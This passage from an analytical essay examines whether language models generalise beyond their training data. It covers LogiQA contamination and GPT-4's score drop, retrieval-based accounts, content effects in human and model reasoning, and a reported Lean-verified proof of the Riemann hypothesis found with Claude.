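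This is a serious point about how to read a model's explanations, but whether the model can generalise beyond its training data is a separate question. A model whose written steps don't justify its answer may still solve problems unlike those in its training data.

The retrieval view could also become impossible to test. In 2024 Kambhampati argued that fine-tuning a model on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval from memory. If every improvement through training counts as better retrieval, no score could count against the view. A testable version would be that training improves scores only on problems similar to those used in training. The results with random strings make this less likely but don't rule it out, because developers keep their training problems secret and may have included disguised planning tasks.

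Jiang and Zhai provide some evidence that the kind of training matters. When they fine-tuned models on solved examples of their ordering puzzles, the models improved little on kinds of puzzle left out of the training. Reinforcement learning transferred better to those puzzles, but the models still failed many of them. Premise 5 depends on the assumption that such differences between training methods don't matter.

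Later scores on logic exams are also evidence against a fixed limit. QwQ-32B did equally well on both LogiQA sets, and several models scored above 95% on an LSAT from 2025. The planning results are stronger evidence, because the researchers created the tasks themselves.

### How practice turns reasoning into routine

Heavy practice on one type of question can let a model answer new ones out of habit, which Nwadike and colleagues compare to "muscle memory". They distinguish three ways of getting an answer right. Memorisation reproduces a text almost exactly. Comprehension, in their special sense, relies on learned associations that survive rewording. Reasoning is a search in which each step depends on the result of the last, and the solver must decide when to stop. A model can rely on memorisation when test questions have leaked, and on comprehension when it has had large amounts of practice.

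Nwadike and colleagues use a LogiQA question to illustrate reasoning. In the question, someone reads a report that a special programme for children aged three to five improves their chances at school, and concludes that offering it to all children would help them too. According to the official answer, the flaw is that the investigators unknowingly included many children who had already received some other education. Nwadike and colleagues say that a model can't answer this by memorisation or association alone. But the question has been online for years, so a model could have memorised it, and a model trained on hundreds of arguments about unrepresentative groups may recognise the flaw at once. They also take examples of both comprehension and reasoning from ReClor, so a single ReClor score mixes the two.

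The argument about routine doesn't explain GPT-4's drop. Practice on twenty years of civil service papers should help about equally with a paper from 2021 and one from 2022. If only routine mattered, the two scores should have been close.

Nwadike and colleagues also describe a limit that very probably does hold in principle. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token it produces. Theoretical work they cite indicates that such a network, if it has to answer at once, can't solve problems whose number of dependent steps grows without bound. Writing out intermediate steps removes this barrier, because each token can build on the ones before. In an idealised setting, a transformer can carry out any computation if it can write enough tokens for the computation's length.

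Liu's team told GPT-4 to answer immediately with a letter, so this limit may well have affected its scores. But it would apply to old and new questions alike, so it could contribute to the drop only if the 2022 questions needed more steps than the older ones, as questions full of "if" and "only if" perhaps do. The limit depends on how much a model is allowed to write, and more training data wouldn't remove it.

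### If contamination can rarely be ruled out

Landgrebe and Smith argue more generally that contamination "can rarely be ruled out", because no detection method is consistently reliable. They are right about most public benchmarks, including LogiQA 2.0.

But doubt about high scores is only a reason to withhold judgement about them. To conclude from the drop that GPT-4 has a limit, we would need a reason to believe that it lacks the ability. Landgrebe and Smith discuss a parallel case. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test built partly from private code, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older SWE-bench Verified. They warn that some of the gap comes from the new test's longer and harder tasks. The same warning applies to LogiQA22.

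Landgrebe and Smith base their case for a limit on a separate, mathematical argument. A low error rate on past data guarantees a low error rate in future only if the future data come from the same distribution. They hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over past cases can be a poor guide to a single case. Their example is a gamble that each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round.

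This argument applies poorly to exam questions for two reasons. First, the absence of a guarantee means only that a model's past scores can't prove it will succeed, not that it will fail. Second, the rules of logic don't change over time, so whatever follows from "every bus that stops at the harbour also stops at the museum" also followed from it in 2021. Landgrebe and Smith direct their argument at open-ended surroundings such as human conversation, which they distinguish from systems that explicit equations can describe. A logic exam is much closer to those systems, so even if they are right about conversation, their argument gives no reason to expect a drop on LogiQA22.

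### People reason worse about unfamiliar content too

People don't reason equally well about familiar and unfamiliar material. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that the subject matter of a problem changes how well people handle its logic. Premise 4, however, relies on the assumption that a real reasoner would do equally well on both kinds of material.

The classic example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. Which cards must you turn over to check it? The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. Many more get it right when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, although the logic is the same. *Language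 models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which even mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both groups did well on very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and the content made no detectable difference. On syllogisms, both tended to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion was believable.

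The Wason task was hard for both people and models. People had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would be right one time in six, and overall they did not do significantly better. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the abstract ones. The larger models generally did better than people, and two of them beat chance even on abstract rules. They also made different mistakes from people, so they resemble people only partly.

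Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in newer models with 1,280 syllogisms. Their measure averages two differences in accuracy:

CE = ½ [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

A conclusion is "plausible" if it is true in the real world. The score measures how much plausibility affects a model's judgements of whether arguments are valid: 0 means it makes no difference, and 1 means the model judges by plausibility alone. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it was right on 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 61% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it was right on 98% with implausible conclusions and 68% with plausible ones. The average of the two differences gives a score of 0.35. When the model wrote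 out its reasoning first, its score fell to 0.10. The newer Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.21 to 0.01.

The researchers then averaged each model's internal activity for arguments it labelled valid, subtracted the average for those it labelled invalid, and did the same for true and false statements. The two resulting directions were similar, and adding the truth direction could change whether a model labelled an argument valid. The researchers also built a correction that separated the two directions and made the model more accurate. Because written reasoning or a small adjustment can largely remove this bias, it is unlikely to be a permanent limit.

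Unfamiliar words don't always prevent a model from solving a puzzle. In Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B got 87% right when invented words replaced comparatives like "taller". But with invented words for directions, its accuracy on the reworded puzzles was only 55%, close to guessing, even though the prompt specified which words were opposites.

People can also score lower when they reason about unfamiliar material, so a lower score on such material doesn't prove that a test-taker can't reason. But these content effects don't explain GPT-4's drop. The 2022 exam questions cover the same sort of everyday subjects as the older ones, and the human average fell by only 3 points.

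### A proof that no training set contained

The most direct test of whether a model can generalise beyond its training data is a problem that had no known solution when the model was trained. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model.

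The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers isolated the statement of the hypothesis from Lean's standard mathematical library and confirmed with two independent tools that the proof established exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his own checks and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

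This result avoids both main problems with exam scores, because nobody had a proof that could have leaked into the training data, and the verdict doesn't depend on a disputed answer key. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote its results in Lean.

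Alpöge, the human partner, says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so the proof doesn't show what the model would have done alone. But a system that could only repeat or lightly rearrange its training data would not have outpaced him on an unsolved problem, so he shouldn't get all the credit for what was new.

Another reply is that the proof builds on known mathematics, which is true. Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results it uses, but every human proof builds on earlier ones too. If combining known results into a valid argument for something nobody could prove before counts as retrieval, then mathematicians also work by retrieval, and we learn little by calling it a limit.

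Kambhampati's view is easier to defend. He has long recommended using a language model to propose ideas and a separate program to check them reliably, and Lean is such a program. The proof is therefore compatible with his claim that a model's answers need outside checking, and it doesn't show that Claude can be trusted to judge its own arguments. It does show that Claude's ideas can lead well beyond what was already known, because a checker can reject bad steps but doesn't come up with the good ones.

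The proof therefore refutes the claim that language models cannot in principle go beyond their training data, at least for models that are trained by current methods and can write at length and check their work. The evidence on fixed amounts of computation gives some support to a narrower claim, that models cannot do so if they learn only from predicting text and must answer immediately, but this claim does not apply to language models in general.

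None of this shows whether GPT-4 had memorised LogiQA questions in 2023, or affects the claim about benchmark style. A model can prove new theorems and still have an inflated score on a particular test. If its developers trained it on thousands of questions like the ones in that test, it will do better there than on equally hard questions of another kind.

Skill in formal logic may not even carry over to ordinary arguments. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that reasoning models are nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but match everyday reasoning much less well where the two differ. For instance, most listeners take "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn" to mean that there will be no money without mowing, but textbook logic doesn't allow that conclusion. Many questions in civil service and law school exams depend on everyday judgements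 like this, so we can't predict how a model will do on them from a proof in number theory.
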